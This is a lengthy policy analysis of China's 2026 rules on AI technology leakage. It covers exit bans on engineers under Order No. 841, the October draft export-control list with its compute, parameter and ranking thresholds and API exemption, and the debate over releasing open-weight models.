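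Timing is a further problem for officials. They usually fear that the engineer will share what she knows after she arrives, but a ban on the technology ground requires a breach, and she may not have committed one before she leaves. Officials can act if she has already sent files to the rival. If she has only signed a contract, they would have to treat accepting the job as the first step of an illegal transfer. Nothing in Article 4 clearly supports this, though the officials' remarks about people who leave and then transfer technology suggest that they would like to stop such departures early.

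Song and Guan still advise particular caution when employees join overseas competitors or a core team relocates. They recommend that companies review export controls, confidentiality, intellectual property and data transfers before such an employee leaves, and they list AI researchers among the staff for whom this matters most. They concede that even a lawful job change can attract scrutiny.

The engineer's employer could also try to stop her by suing her over trade secrets or a non-compete agreement. The *Exit and Entry Control Law of the People's Republic of China* (2012) lets a court keep someone in the country while a civil case is unresolved, and the court could do this without any finding by MOFCOM. If officials had put her on the list for prior travel approval, they could refuse her permission to travel.

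Once she was working abroad, officials could forbid her to leave China for up to three years after her next visit home if they decided that her work for the rival was unlawful and endangered national security or interests. Human Rights in China (HRIC, 2026) objects that this procedure involves no court, charge or defence, and that people may discover they cannot leave only after they have returned. HRIC is mainly worried about bans for political activity, such as attending a rally or giving an interview, but an engineer abroad would have the same difficulty judging whether it was safe to visit her parents.

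### An engineer who attends a conference

A researcher who travels abroad to present an already public paper at a machine-learning conference has almost certainly not exported restricted technology, because Announcement No. 48 excludes AI technologies that have entered the public domain through open-source release or academic papers from the proposed controls. A MOFCOM spokesperson repeated the exclusion on the day of the announcement. Asked about AI products sold abroad, the spokesperson said the basic test is whether restricted technology moves out of China.

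The exclusion covers only what the paper contains. A researcher from another laboratory might ask over dinner why a training run failed or which data the team left out, and an answer that went beyond the published work could disclose a technical secret. Song and Guan mention spoken communication, portable devices and remote access among the possible routes for a transfer, so a company might also worry about a laptop that held unpublished code. These risks come from what the engineer does at the conference, and a company can reduce them by agreeing on limits with him beforehand and sending him with a clean computer.

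A paper presented for the first time at the conference is harder to classify. MOFCOM's exclusion applies to technology that is "already" public, and the talk may be the technology's first public disclosure. Posting the paper online before travelling would help only if the posting did not need permission. The question would not arise for most conference papers, since they do not contain technology on any control list.

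Attending the conference therefore gives MOFCOM no ground for a ban. But the unpublished approval system may affect the conference speaker more than the departing engineer, because he may need approval for every conference and she needs to leave only once. The reports suggest that approval depends on his importance, not on what he plans to present. Officials could refuse permission to a leading researcher even if his entire talk was already online, or grant it too late for him to get a visa.

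### The argument over how far the order reaches

Song and Guan argue that Order No. 841 does not allow the authorities to restrict a person "solely by reason of his or her occupation or employer". They emphasise that a restriction requires a violation, that only departments under the State Council can decide to impose it, and that the order does not create a general system of exit approvals. They also say that the rules are not intended to tighten controls on the movement of people.

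State media gave a similar account. China.com.cn (2026), a government news portal, said it was a misreading to think the order would make it harder for ordinary people to go abroad. In the official newspaper Legal Daily, Lin (2026) stressed the safety of Chinese travellers and the fight against cross-border fraud, gambling and drug trafficking. This account is probably accurate for most citizens, because they have no restricted technology to export, but it is less reassuring to those who do.

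Outside China, many analysts saw a large extension of state power. Henry Gao, a law professor at Singapore Management University, called Article 4 the most important part of the order and said it greatly expanded the power to impose exit bans. He saw it as reversing the relative freedom to travel that had developed since the 1990s, and advised people to leave while they could, according to a Taiwanese report reposted by Aboluowang (2026). Asia Times (2026) described stopping experienced engineers from leaking know-how as one of the order's main purposes. GRICI described a shift from opening up for the sake of development to restricting movement for the sake of security.

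Much of the disagreement is about what a few words mean. "May endanger" sets a low standard, and the phrase for the rules that a person must have broken ends in 等 (*děng*), which can mean "and others". Officials could therefore base a ban on breaches of other rules, perhaps those on data or outbound investment. The same word follows "commerce" in the list of authorities that can impose a ban, so MOFCOM is only one of the departments with this power.

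The lawyers are right about the technology ground, under which it would be unlawful to ban an engineer who had broken no rule. But this offers limited protection if the department that wants the ban also decides whether the engineer broke a rule, and is allowed to keep its reasons secret.

The 2012 law also contains a broader power. Its Article 12(5) lets State Council departments forbid exit to citizens who may endanger national security or interests, and it does not mention a violation. Song and Guan cite this paragraph as the existing legal basis for the order. The authorities therefore did not need Order No. 841 to stop an AI specialist from leaving, and an official without evidence of the breach it requires could still use the older law. That law requires a decision about the danger posed by a particular person, so a blanket ban on AI engineers would be difficult to reconcile with it,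 though the effect on an individual engineer might be the same.

The order mainly gave MOFCOM a clause written for trade enforcement. The threat of being unable to leave may deter an engineer more than a fine on the company would. Dylan Loh, the political scientist who had commented on the Manus case, said the restrictions "send a message" about leaks in sensitive areas (The New Indian Express, *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'*, 2026).

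Hamamoto (2026), in *China Will Restrict Exit for Technology Cases from September 15*, compares the order with American rules on "deemed exports", which also regulate knowledge carried by people. Those rules treat the release of controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's country. They require a licence to share the technology but do not normally stop American engineers from leaving the country because of what they know, whereas the Chinese order restricts the citizen's departure. The comparison therefore supports the need to control technical knowledge better than it supports doing so by restricting exit.

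Exit bans were already common in China. Jamestown's *Beijing entrenches asymmetric closed door strategy* counts 14 laws that authorised them by 2023, four of them enacted between 2018 and 2022. In a search of published civil and criminal judgments, mentions of exit bans roughly doubled every year from 2021 to 2024. Many of these cases probably concern unpaid debts, and a mention in a judgment is not always a new ban, so the figures are weak evidence about AI. They do show that the authorities were used to imposing exit bans before they applied them to technology exports. According to Nation Thailand, the supply chain decrees of April 2026 had also extended exit bans to employees of foreign companies involved in sanctions on China.

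Jamestown also explains that control over people is useful in disputes over companies, because officials can exert pressure over an asset abroad if the person who controls it is in China. The reported restrictions on Manus's founders fit this description, but they date from March 2026, so they cannot have been based on an order that took effect six months later.

### Bans imposed so far

No exit ban under the technology ground of Order No. 841 appears to have become public by early December 2026, less than three months after the order took effect. The authorities do not have to publish their decisions, and people hoping to have a ban lifted have good reason not to speak to journalists. The absence of known cases is therefore weak evidence that MOFCOM has not used the power, and it does not indicate how MOFCOM will use it.

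The order cannot be the legal basis for stopping a spouse who has never handled controlled technology from taking a holiday, because Article 4 requires a breach by the person who is stopped. If officials did refuse such a trip, they would be relying on another law or on the family's willingness to comply. Wu presents the order as a legal source for the later tightening, and the timing has encouraged the impression that the order led to it, since the reports about families appeared two weeks after the order took effect.

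Chong Ja Ian, a political scientist at the National University of Singapore, told AFP on the day the order took effect that it gave China a "wide remit". He said outsiders would learn how officials interpreted it only once there were cases. The most informative case would be a ban on an engineer who had accepted a foreign job but not yet disclosed anything, because MOFCOM would have to either say what rule the engineer had broken or invoke the national security exception without explanation.

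## The October 2026 draft list of controlled AI technologies

Before October 2026, little in the export catalogue clearly applied to large language models. Its best-known AI entries dated from 2020 and covered speech, exam marking and personalised recommendation. On 16 October, MOFCOM and the Ministry of Science and Technology proposed adding 23 AI technologies, including the technology behind the strongest models, advanced agents and very large computing clusters. The list is still a draft, but it is the fullest official account of what Chinese AI companies need permission to transfer abroad.

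### The summer talks with companies

Chinese authorities had been discussing tighter controls with the industry since at least July. Reuters reported that month that officials had talked to major technology companies about restricting overseas access to China's most advanced models, including unreleased ones (cited in *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry*, Reuters via AsiaOne, 2026). The companies included Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai, a Beijing developer formerly called Zhipu.

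Officials reportedly also raised the idea of making leaks of proprietary AI a national security offence. Some of these leaks are already crimes in China. Since 2021, anyone who steals, buys or illegally provides trade secrets for a foreign organisation or individual has faced up to five years in prison, or longer in serious cases. A national security offence could apply even if the company had agreed to the transfer. It could also let officials prosecute someone for passing on a laboratory's methods without first classifying those methods as state secrets.

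Neither idea appears in the October draft. The second could not have been included, because only China's national legislature can create crimes. The ministries could have proposed limits on access but chose to exempt it. MOFCOM's spokesperson said in October that the ministries had fully heard the views of major companies before publishing the draft. Those companies earn money abroad by selling access to their models, so they probably argued for the exemption, though no record of the talks is public. Officials may also have postponed limits on access instead of abandoning them.

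### What the ministries published

Announcement No. 48 is a short notice with two annexes. The first defines 40 technologies that the ministries want to add to the catalogue: 23 in AI, 12 in solar power and 5 in biomedicine. The second is a registration form for exporters. In questions and answers released the same day, MOFCOM said that 14 of the 40 would go on the prohibited list and 26 on the restricted list. The public had until 15 November to comment.

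China appears not to have published a final list by early December. Token Runner's *Beijing's Turn* (2026), a detailed account from a website that makes explanatory films about AI, found neither an amended draft nor a final catalogue on the ministry's pages on 28 October. The ministries took about six months to finalise the battery technologies proposed in January 2025, and about a year to finalise the catalogue of December 2023. At either pace, the AI entries would take effect in 2027, possibly with different thresholds from those in the draft.

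CSET's *Chinese Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export* (2025), an annotated translation, presents the battery additions as evidence of China's confidence that it led the world in battery manufacturing. The solar entries in the new draft fit that pattern, but the AI entries do not, since American companies still have the strongest models. The ministries are now willing to restrict technology in a field where China is close behind the leader.

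MOFCOM called the revision routine and said it was not aimed at any country, region or entity. Its stated purpose was to prevent "技术失控和不当扩散" ("loss of control over technology and improper diffusion"). This is about as close as MOFCOM has come to naming leakage as a target in AI. In 2017 the State Council used the same word for diffusion, 扩散, for something it wanted to encourage. MOFCOM's wording refers only to "improper" diffusion, which it has not defined.

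On AI, the spokesperson first discussed misuse. Tools that write malicious code could help someone attack critical infrastructure, defence networks or government systems, and the spokesperson warned of what might happen if "non-state actors" obtained them. AsiaOne reports that the hacking abilities of American frontier models such as Anthropic's Mythos had worried Beijing.

State media put more emphasis on the loss of valuable technology. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) describes the aim as preventing the "outflow" of core technologies. It quotes Cui Fan, the trade professor who in 2020 linked two new catalogue entries to ByteDance. Cui complains that some countries restrict China's research while forcing it to transfer technology, and says that updating the catalogue would keep cutting-edge technologies from being "cherry-picked".

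The entries suggest that officials had both purposes in mind. The ban on exporting malware generators is clearly meant to protect security. The restriction on any model in the global top ten seems aimed more at protecting China's competitive position, although such a model may also be dangerous if misused.

### The AI entries

The announcement groups the 23 AI technologies under large models, agents, computing clusters and information processing. The table lists the main ones, based on Token Runner's reading of the annex and on descriptions by MOFCOM and Global Times. Catalogue codes end in J for prohibited technology (禁止) and X for restricted technology (限制).

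| Technology | Category | What the entry covers |
|---|---|---|
| Models trained on core data (266501J) | Prohibited | Large models that developers train on China's core data and then offer as a service |
| Agents for sensitive users | Prohibited | Agents that serve critical information infrastructure, national defence or core government work |
| Malicious code tools | Prohibited | AI-driven generation and mutation of malicious code |
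| The strongest models (266504X) | Restricted | Models that meet a test of training compute, size or global ranking |
| Advanced agents (266505X) | Restricted | Systems with at least 20-step task decomposition, 60 agents working at once and 200 tools |
| AI chips (266506X) | Restricted | Chip design at 14 nanometres or below, and advanced packaging |
| Computing clusters (266507X) | Restricted | Technology for clusters of more than 10,000 accelerator cards |
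| Vulnerability discovery | Restricted | AI-assisted searches for security flaws in software |
| Information processing | Restricted | AI information processing and voiceprint recognition, which identifies people by their voices |

The first entry extends the protection of data to models trained on them. The Data Security Law defines core data as data that bear on national security, the lifelines of the economy, important aspects of people's livelihoods or major public interests. A model can memorise and reproduce parts of its training data, so someone who obtained its weights might recover information that could not legally have left the country. The draft does not require proof that a particular model has memorised anything.

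Models trained on important data, the less sensitive class, would probably be restricted rather than prohibited. Global Times quotes Zhao Qiuyan, a researcher at a machinery industry institute, as saying that the draft prohibits "core large models" and restricts "important large models". "Core" and "important" match the two classes of data in the law.

The draft prohibits the export of AI agents based on whom they serve and restricts it based on what they can do. Even a simple program that helps run a power grid could therefore be prohibited. The published figures for the restricted category should help start-ups like Manus, whose owners had none to consult when they sold it. A founder could count a system's tools and parallel agents before talking to a buyer, although the security review would still apply whatever the result.

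The chip entry could have hurt Chinese companies more than foreign ones. Chip designers often send their designs to factories abroad, and 14 nanometres is a manufacturing generation more than ten years old, so the entry covers many current designs. MOFCOM therefore promises automatic licences for chips that overseas factories make for Chinese companies. The cluster entry has a similar concession for companies that build and run their own computing centres abroad.

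The draft would ban exports of malicious code generators, which have little legitimate use, but would only restrict exports of AI tools for finding software vulnerabilities, presumably because defenders need to find the same flaws as attackers. Since 2021, Chinese rules have barred anyone from giving undisclosed vulnerabilities to foreign organisations other than the product's maker. The draft would add a control on the AI that finds them. A general-purpose model that is very good at hacking might also fall under the entry on vulnerability discovery, whatever its size.

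The entries all cover technology rather than the products made with it. The spokesperson said the controls exclude products, though the draft includes some solar manufacturing equipment. A foreign company could therefore buy a Chinese AI chip but would need an approved exporter to get its design. For a language model, the controlled technology would include the weights and the know-how behind them, such as training methods.

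The list's coverage of know-how affects how other rules apply. Article 13 of Order No. 837, on outbound investment, covers only prohibited and restricted technology. If the technology of the strongest models is added to the restricted list, a company that sends ten engineers to Singapore to rebuild its model could breach that article even if none of them takes any files. MOFCOM could also more easily identify the breach it needs for an exit ban.

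### Three tests for the strongest models

A model meets entry 266504X if it passes any one of these tests:

- Its developer used at least 10^26 operations to train it.
- It has at least 2 trillion parameters, the numerical values that training adjusts.
- Its abilities have reached a "globally leading level" (全球领先水平). A note in the annex defines this as a place in the global top ten on mainstream public evaluations at the time of export.

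Developers can estimate the first number with a standard approximation:

training operations ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

Tokens are the fragments of text that a model reads. For each token, a model does roughly one multiplication and one addition per active parameter. Working out how to adjust the parameters during training takes about four more operations, for a total of about six. Only active parameters count because many current models are divided into parts, called experts, and use only a few of them for any given token. A very large model can therefore take relatively little computation to train.

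Take a model with 1.5 trillion parameters in total, of which 40 billion are active, trained on 30 trillion tokens:

6 × (4 × 10^10) × (3 × 10^13) = 7.2 × 10^24 operations

That is about a fourteenth of the compute threshold. The model also has only three quarters of the parameters needed for the size test, so the ranking is the only one of the three tests it could meet. To reach 10^26 operations with the same design, the developer would need to train on about 417 trillion tokens. If it kept to 30 trillion tokens, it would need about 556 billion active parameters, nearly fourteen times as many as the model has.

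The formula leaves out reinforcement learning, which developers often use after the main training run. In this stage, the model makes many attempts at a problem and learns from those that succeed. This can take a great deal of computing power, and a developer would presumably have to count it. In this example, though, the additional training would have to use about thirteen times as much compute as the main run before the model crossed the threshold.

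The compute test is thus likely to miss many efficient models, which Chinese developers have reason to build because US controls limit the advanced chips they can buy. The size test suits Chinese models better. In August 2026, *10万亿参数大模型，注定要被关进笼子里*, an article from the Chinese technology outlet 钛媒体, put Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 at 3.5 trillion parameters and Moonshot's Kimi K3 at 2.8 trillion, and reported that ByteDance was developing a model with several trillion. These figures may be unreliable, since the article wrongly attributes Anthropic's Mythos to OpenAI. If they are correct, the technology behind Qwen 3.8 and Kimi K3 would be restricted regardless of their rankings, except for any part already in the public domain. MOFCOM has not named any models that the list would cover.

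The example compares the model's total parameter count with the threshold, which is the natural reading of a parameter limit. If officials counted only active parameters, hardly any model would reach 2 trillion.

A developer could stay under a size limit by stopping at 1.9 trillion parameters. The ranking test makes that less useful, because a smaller model that competes with the world's best would still need a licence. It is also the only one of the three tests that measures how good a model is rather than how much went into it.

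### Why an API is exempt and a foreign server is not

Most foreign users of Chinese models don't receive a copy. An application programming interface (API) lets a customer's software send requests to a model on the developer's servers and get answers back. MOFCOM says the controls on model exports don't cover offering a restricted model through an API, app or website. The rules are different if the model itself goes abroad.

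| How a restricted model reaches foreign users | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| API, app, website or online software service | Outside the controls on model exports |
| Lightweight version on the user's own device | Outside the controls on model exports |
| Developer's own cloud servers abroad | Technology export; automatic licence available |
| Foreign customer's servers | Technology export; licence needed |
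| New open-source release | Automatic licence available |
| Technology already public through open-source release or academic papers | Outside the controls |

The spokesperson said the single test for these cases is whether restricted technology moves from inside China to outside, as Xinhua also reported. A Brazilian bank that calls a model in Hangzhou through an API receives text. If the bank installs the model in its own data centre, it receives the weights, which its engineers can copy, modify or pass on. The developer cannot get the weights back, but it can close an API account in minutes, so officials who allow API access now can still restrict it later.

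The rule will most affect sales to customers who want to keep their data in-house, such as banks, hospitals and government agencies, which often prefer to run models on their own machines. A Chinese company would need permission for each such sale of a restricted model, and the official review could take about nine weeks, not counting negotiations. An American or French competitor might deliver sooner. Open-weight models would avoid this problem once they were public.

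Developers often serve foreign users from data centres near those users, which complicates the API exemption. If Alibaba answers requests from customers in Jakarta on its own servers in Singapore, the API calls are exempt, but copying the weights to Singapore is an export. MOFCOM offers automatic licences for such exports because it considers the risk "relatively controllable" when the developer owns the cloud. It is less clear how officials would treat a developer that rents servers from an American cloud company, which would control the hardware holding the weights even though customers could use the model only through an API.

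The exemption for users' devices does not follow from the test, because when a company sells a phone in Germany with a small model on it, the weights leave China. Officials probably think that a version small enough to run on a phone has lost most of what made the original worth protecting. That is a reasonable judgment, but it means the controls depend on a technology's value as well as on whether it crosses the border.

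Technology can also leak through an API. A competitor can send a model millions of questions and train another model on the answers, a practice called distillation. The competitor would not get the original model's weights or training recipe, but might reproduce some of its abilities. The draft leaves developers to deal with distillation through their terms of service and technical limits.

The published exemption applies to "restricted" models (限制类大模型) and does not mention prohibited ones. It therefore might not allow a company that trained a model on core data to offer the model to foreigners through an API.

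### Automatic licences

An automatic licence is a lighter form of approval, and the spokesperson described the aim as "即报即出" ("export as soon as you report"). It would be available for open-source releases, overseas data centres, chip manufacturing, joint research that uses foreign resources, and work on international standards. The ministry also promised extra help for exports intended for training, sharing technology or writing common rules between members of the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China proposed in 2025.

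These concessions keep most of the industry's current business legal. Ren Qing, a lawyer at the Beijing firm Global Law Office, said in China Daily's *Draft revision aims to better streamline tech exports* (2026) that the additions were limited to "core, foundational and advanced technologies" and would not unduly disrupt cooperation with other countries.

Even an automatic licence, unlike an exemption, requires the company to apply. MOFCOM would learn what each developer was sending abroad and to whom, and could later tighten approval for a particular technology or destination. A laboratory that can now publish without permission would depend on the ministry continuing to approve applications quickly.

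### The registration duty

One part of the announcement took effect at once. Since 16 October, companies have had to register on MOFCOM's online system before exporting any of the 40 technologies, and must continue to do so until the revised catalogue takes effect. The duty applies in four situations:

- The exporter transfers ownership of the technology abroad, for example by selling a patent.
- The owner licenses technology in China for use abroad.
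- The owner or actual controller of technology in China becomes a foreign party.
- MOFCOM tells exporters that some other situation requires registration.

Exporters must identify themselves and the recipient, and state the destination, the technology, its intended use and the expected value. They must also register exports, including licensing deals, that had begun but were not complete on 16 October. Within a week, the Shanghai developer MiniMax told the Hong Kong stock exchange that it had registered.

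Registering an export does not require MOFCOM to approve it, and the announcement sets no waiting period. A company could therefore in principle register a technology that the ministries plan to prohibit and then export it, as long as the current catalogue and other laws allowed the transfer. But registration gives officials advance notice of the deal, and they could then use another power, such as a security review, to stop it.

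The third situation resembles the Manus case, in which officials either learned of Meta's purchase too late to stop it from closing or did not act in time. Under the new duty, the parties would have to register before a foreign buyer took control of a listed technology. It is uncertain whether this would have covered Manus itself, because its owners had already moved to Singapore and might have argued that the technology was no longer in China.

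The registration duty is harder to apply to some other cases. A developer that copies its model to its own server abroad keeps ownership and may not sign a licence with anyone, yet MOFCOM intends to treat the copying as an export under the final catalogue. Until the catalogue is final, some companies might not register such copies, though cautious ones probably would. The announcement does not set a penalty for failing to register.

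### How the American controls differ

American export controls on AI began with hardware. A rule that took effect in October 2022 restricted sales of advanced chips to China. Token Runner says that Washington controls the hardware, while Beijing proposes to control the know-how and leave the service open. This fairly summarizes the main rules in October 2026, but the United States has twice extended controls to models.

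The first attempt was the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, which the US Commerce Department issued in January 2025. It would have required licences to export the weights of closed models trained with at least 10^26 operations, the same threshold as in the Chinese draft. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would withdraw the rule, before companies had to comply with its main requirements. MOFCOM says it consulted international practice, and it may have taken the figure from the Framework or from a 2023 American executive order, which used it as a reporting threshold.

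The Commerce Department excluded open-weight models from the 2025 rule. It also excluded closed models that were less capable than the best open ones, since there was little point in guarding their weights when anyone could download a better model. China's proposed exclusion for public technology is narrower in this respect, because a Chinese model with 2 trillion parameters would remain restricted even if a foreign laboratory released a stronger one for free.

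In the second American attempt, the Commerce Department barred foreign parties from using two AI models, according to a 22 June 2026 bulletin from Shenzhen's trade promotion centre. By 6 July the centre was reporting that the department had revoked its export control order on Anthropic's core models, so Anthropic's foreign customers faced a restriction for a few weeks at most.

That order went further than the Chinese draft because it stopped foreigners from using the models at all, whereas MOFCOM would let them use even a restricted model through an API. But the American order applied only to particular models from one company and soon ended. The Chinese list would be a standing rule for any developer whose model met the criteria.

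Chinese officials were discussing limits on overseas access with companies the same summer that Washington imposed such limits and then withdrew them. They may have learned from the American case how disruptive a ban would be, or how much business Chinese developers could win from customers who had lost access to an American model. No official has publicly linked the exemption to the American limits, and objections from Chinese companies would be enough to explain it.

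The American chip rules are aimed mainly at China and are less strict for allies, while the Chinese draft applies to every destination, with easier terms for members of one organisation. An exporter would need a licence to send a restricted model to Moscow as well as to San Francisco. This fits the ministry's claim that it was not targeting any particular country, and suggests that officials want to keep track of the technology wherever it goes.

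### Can a ranking be a legal threshold?

A company can calculate its model's training compute and parameter count, but the model's ranking also depends on competitors and evaluators. A model might be twelfth in the world when its developer begins talks with a foreign customer and eighth when the developer is due to deliver the weights, perhaps because of an update or a change in an evaluator's method. The annex uses the ranking at the time of export, so the developer would then need a licence that it had no reason to apply for earlier. The earlier talks, held without a letter of intent, could also look like a breach.

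A Chinese model could also become free to export because American laboratories released several stronger models in one month and pushed it out of the top ten, provided that it was below the other two thresholds. Companies might find it quicker to wait for this than to apply. Some might keep a model off public leaderboards, or submit a weaker version.

MOFCOM could reply that fixed numerical thresholds become outdated. A threshold that only the most advanced models meet one year may cover ordinary models two years later, forcing officials to revise the catalogue. The ministry promised to remove technologies from the list as they become outdated, and a ranking does this automatically for any model that the other tests do not cover. The American rule of 2025 also adjusted as models improved, since its exclusion for weaker closed models expanded whenever someone released a better open one.

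A moving threshold is defensible if exporters can tell where it is on a given day. "Mainstream" evaluations do not provide that certainty, because leaderboards rank models differently. One may measure coding, another mathematics, and a third which answers users prefer, and a model can lead on one while ranking thirtieth on another. The outcome also depends on whether the top ten counts models or developers. If several versions from each American company took separate places, the top ten might include no Chinese model. Officials could solve much of this by naming the evaluations and fixing the ranking as of the day a company applies.

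The ranking test is also weakest for unreleased models, which were among those officials discussed in July, because a model that nobody outside the company has tested has no public ranking. If such a model also falls below the compute and size thresholds, like the one in the example, it meets none of the three tests, and its developer could sell the weights to a foreign buyer. An unreleased model may be worth more to a rival than one the public can already use. To stop the sale, officials would have to rely on another entry or on a review of the sale itself.

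### Exporters as their own judges

The spokesperson said that exporters must decide for themselves whether the registration duty covers their technology. American exporters also classify their own products, and a developer knows better than any official how much compute it used. The ministry said that most of the proposed entries have specific technical indicators, which should make the decision easier.

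The difficulty is greatest when the answer depends on information the company lacks. A developer that collected trillions of tokens from the internet and from business partners may not know whether they include core data. The CAC faced a similar problem with data exports, and in March 2024 it provided that companies need not declare data as important in a security assessment unless regulators have told them or publicly announced that the data are important. Announcement No. 48 gives exporters of AI technology no comparable protection.

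American companies that are in doubt can ask the Commerce Department for a formal classification. MOFCOM invites exporters to consult the two ministries but does not say whether their answer would bind officials later. An informal reply by phone would be of little use to a founder whose deal was investigated a year later.

For now, a company that is unsure can register with little burden, and MOFCOM would gain a fuller picture of the industry if many did so. Unnecessary caution will do more harm once the entries are final, because an ordinary licence application takes weeks and could drive away a customer. A company that wrongly decides it does not need a licence could be fined up to five times its gains. Its staff could also face exit bans, which Order No. 841 allows officials to impose even if the breach was not deliberate.

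## Whether releasing open weights counts as leakage

Under the October draft, a Chinese company would need an ordinary licence to sell a restricted model's weights to one foreign bank, but could give the same weights to the whole world under an automatic licence. An open release is not leakage if the state permits it, though the looser rule for open releases seems at odds with keeping valuable technology in China. Chinese authorities have so far tolerated such releases and often praised them, partly for reasons that depend on Chinese models being slightly behind American ones.

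### Why the state favours open weights

Open weights have spread Chinese technology quickly. *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026) reports that downloads of Chinese open models overtook those of American ones for the first time in 2025. Developers have published more than 100,000 derivatives of Alibaba's Qwen on Hugging Face, a website for sharing models, and Singapore's national AI programme built a recent model on Qwen. Webster suggests that Qwen users may also send more business to Chinese cloud companies.

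Zhang Huibin, a law professor in Chongqing, argues in an article that Cheung and Wang quote that countries which adopt Chinese models will "naturally accept" the technical standards and governance norms that come with them. The download figures do not show this, because a developer abroad can retrain Qwen without adopting any Chinese standard and can later switch to another model.

Open release also helps Chinese laboratories cope with American chip controls. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors in May 2026 that China had only five percent of America's computing power. Webster points out that a laboratory with few chips struggles to serve millions of users while training its next model. Users who download the weights supply their own hardware, and outside developers improve the model at no cost to the laboratory. Cheung and Wang add that Chinese chipmakers can optimise their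 products for a model whose weights are public, which helps them compete with Nvidia.

China's standing abroad is a further reason to allow open releases. At the July conference where Xi praised openness, 29 countries signed on as founding members of the World AI Cooperation Organization. *China narrows AI gap, challenges US influence* (Zheng, 2026) describes "open source" and "inclusive AI" as part of Beijing's case for its own vision of global governance. That case is easier to make while American companies keep even their older models closed.

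Some Chinese scholars also defend open weights on security grounds. A ministry, bank or military unit that has the weights can run a model offline on classified data, and no foreign supplier can cut off the service. This is a good argument for having the weights inside China, but a developer could deliver them to a ministry under a private contract without publishing them.

Companies had their own reasons to release weights. Li Zixuan, a product director at Zhipu (Z.ai), said that the company's flagship model was closed in 2024 and that DeepSeek's success changed its managers' minds. Openness brought fame and American customers who would not have trusted a Chinese company's API. ByteDance, however, keeps its Doubao models closed, and Alibaba withheld the weights of Qwen 3 Max, reportedly after its engineers argued for full release and its managers argued for API revenue.

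### The case for limits

Publishing weights is irreversible, and once other people have modified the files and passed them on, neither the developer nor a regulator can track them. Huang Li, a Chinese scholar whose research has state funding, therefore proposes a negative list. It would bar developers from publishing weights that could help someone make components of biological or chemical weapons or find system vulnerabilities.

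Yuyuan Tantian, the account affiliated with state television, made the opposite case in October. It argued that training a leading model may take tens of thousands of chips, but testing one for dangers takes far fewer resources, so open weights let many more researchers and government departments find problems and build safety tools. The argument is sound but incomplete. The same access helps attackers, and a researcher who finds a serious flaw in a published model cannot make everyone else stop using it.

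Foreign competitors can also study and build on the weights. A senior engineer at Zhipu told Cheung and Wang that this matters little. The engineer argued that most people lack the computing power to use the largest models at a scale that would threaten China's security, and that the United States, which has enough computing power, already has stronger models. Zhipu benefits from open releases, and the point about the United States holds only while Chinese models trail American ones.

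Publishing weights also gives away less than it seems to. A competitor can run and modify the model, but does not get the training data or the engineers' tacit knowledge. Developers often describe some of their methods in technical reports, but they can choose what to leave out. This may be why officials accept the publication of a model while reportedly requiring its designers to ask permission before going abroad.

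Yuyuan Tantian's post makes a similar distinction, praising open source but warning of sensitive technology flowing out "disguised" as commercial cooperation (通过商业合作伪装外流). Officials can see an open release, and Chinese companies get the same weights as everyone else, while a private transfer may give a foreign rival technology that other Chinese companies don't have.

### The Supreme People's Court roundtable

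In May 2026 the Intellectual Property Court of the Supreme People's Court convened a roundtable on open source. One participant, Gu Lingyun, described open weights as digital infrastructure with implications for sovereignty, but worried about the loss of control after release. Another, Chen Bing of Nankai University, proposed three tiers of treatment for open-source technology, based on its sensitivity. His proposal broadly resembles the October draft, although the draft is more lenient towards frontier models.

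| Technology | Chen's proposal | Closest treatment in the October draft |
|---|---|---|
| Basic and general-purpose | Filing with regulators | Mostly outside the list |
| Strategic and frontier | Export controls and a security assessment | Restricted, with an automatic licence for open release |
| Core technology bearing on national security | In principle no open release, or a limited one under strict control | Prohibited, as with models trained on core data |

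Cheung and Wang summarise the top tier as confining the most sensitive models to domestic use. That is a likely result, but the proposal as they report it is about whether to open the technology. A company could keep a model closed and still sell access to foreigners.

The proposal is expert opinion, not a ruling or judicial interpretation from the court, and courts do not write the export catalogue. Cheung and Wang's title says "Beijing" is signalling tiered governance, but they acknowledge in their conclusion that the idea was still being discussed by legal scholars and in party media. Yuyuan Tantian explained similar logic to a general audience in late July, so the idea had at least reached state media before MOFCOM published its draft. There is no public evidence that the drafters took it from Chen.

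### Xi's speech of 17 July 2026

People on both sides of the debate cite Xi's keynote address to the World AI Conference in Shanghai, *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System* (Xi, 2026). The first of its four recommendations to other countries includes the line 鼓励开源开放、合作共享, officially translated as "encourage open source, openness, collaboration and sharing". The speech does not mention model weights, exports or leakage.

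The second recommendation is to keep AI "secure and controllable" (安全可控). Xi called for laws, technical monitoring, early warnings and emergency response, and said AI must always remain under human control. He also asked that measures against loss of control be constantly improved.

Between these passages, Xi described China's own policy with the familiar formula 发展和安全并重, which gives equal weight to development and security. In the official English version, China only "lays great emphasis on safety and security in AI development". Xi then compared AI to a fine horse that must run both fast and steadily, which conveys the balance more clearly.

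News coverage emphasised openness. Semafor's *Xi Jinping casts himself as leader of new AI world order* (2026) reported that Xi vowed to challenge American dominance through open-source models. Webster considers the tension between openness and control unresolved. Kendra Schaefer of Trivium China said in a DigiChina forum on the speech that she thought China was not ready to give up open source, because it could make other countries dependent on Chinese technology, but she expected more testing before release and stricter rules on what companies could publish.

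Other contributors to the forum focused on the warnings. Rebecca Arcesati of MERICS found no earlier case of Xi using the phrase "loss of control" specifically about AI. She could not tell whether the limits then under discussion came from concern about unsafe AI or from a "growing preoccupation with technology and know-how leakage". Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group linked the new tone to the progress of Chinese foundation models. Lu said Chinese decision-makers had treated the models' safety as a distant problem while the models lagged, but the models were now approaching the frontier.

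Three months later, MOFCOM used the speech to justify its draft list. The ministry's spokesperson gave two main considerations behind the AI entries, which were to keep AI technology "secure and controllable" (安全可控) and to "encourage open source and openness, cooperation and sharing" (鼓励开源开放、合作共享), the same words Xi had used. The spokesperson reversed Xi's order by putting control before openness, and cited control to explain the restrictions and openness to explain the automatic licences.

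This supports Webster's interpretation, since officials could cite one speech as authority for both policies. Schaefer's prediction has only partly come true. Developers of restricted models would have to apply before an open release, but the spokesperson did not mention any safety test that a model must pass.

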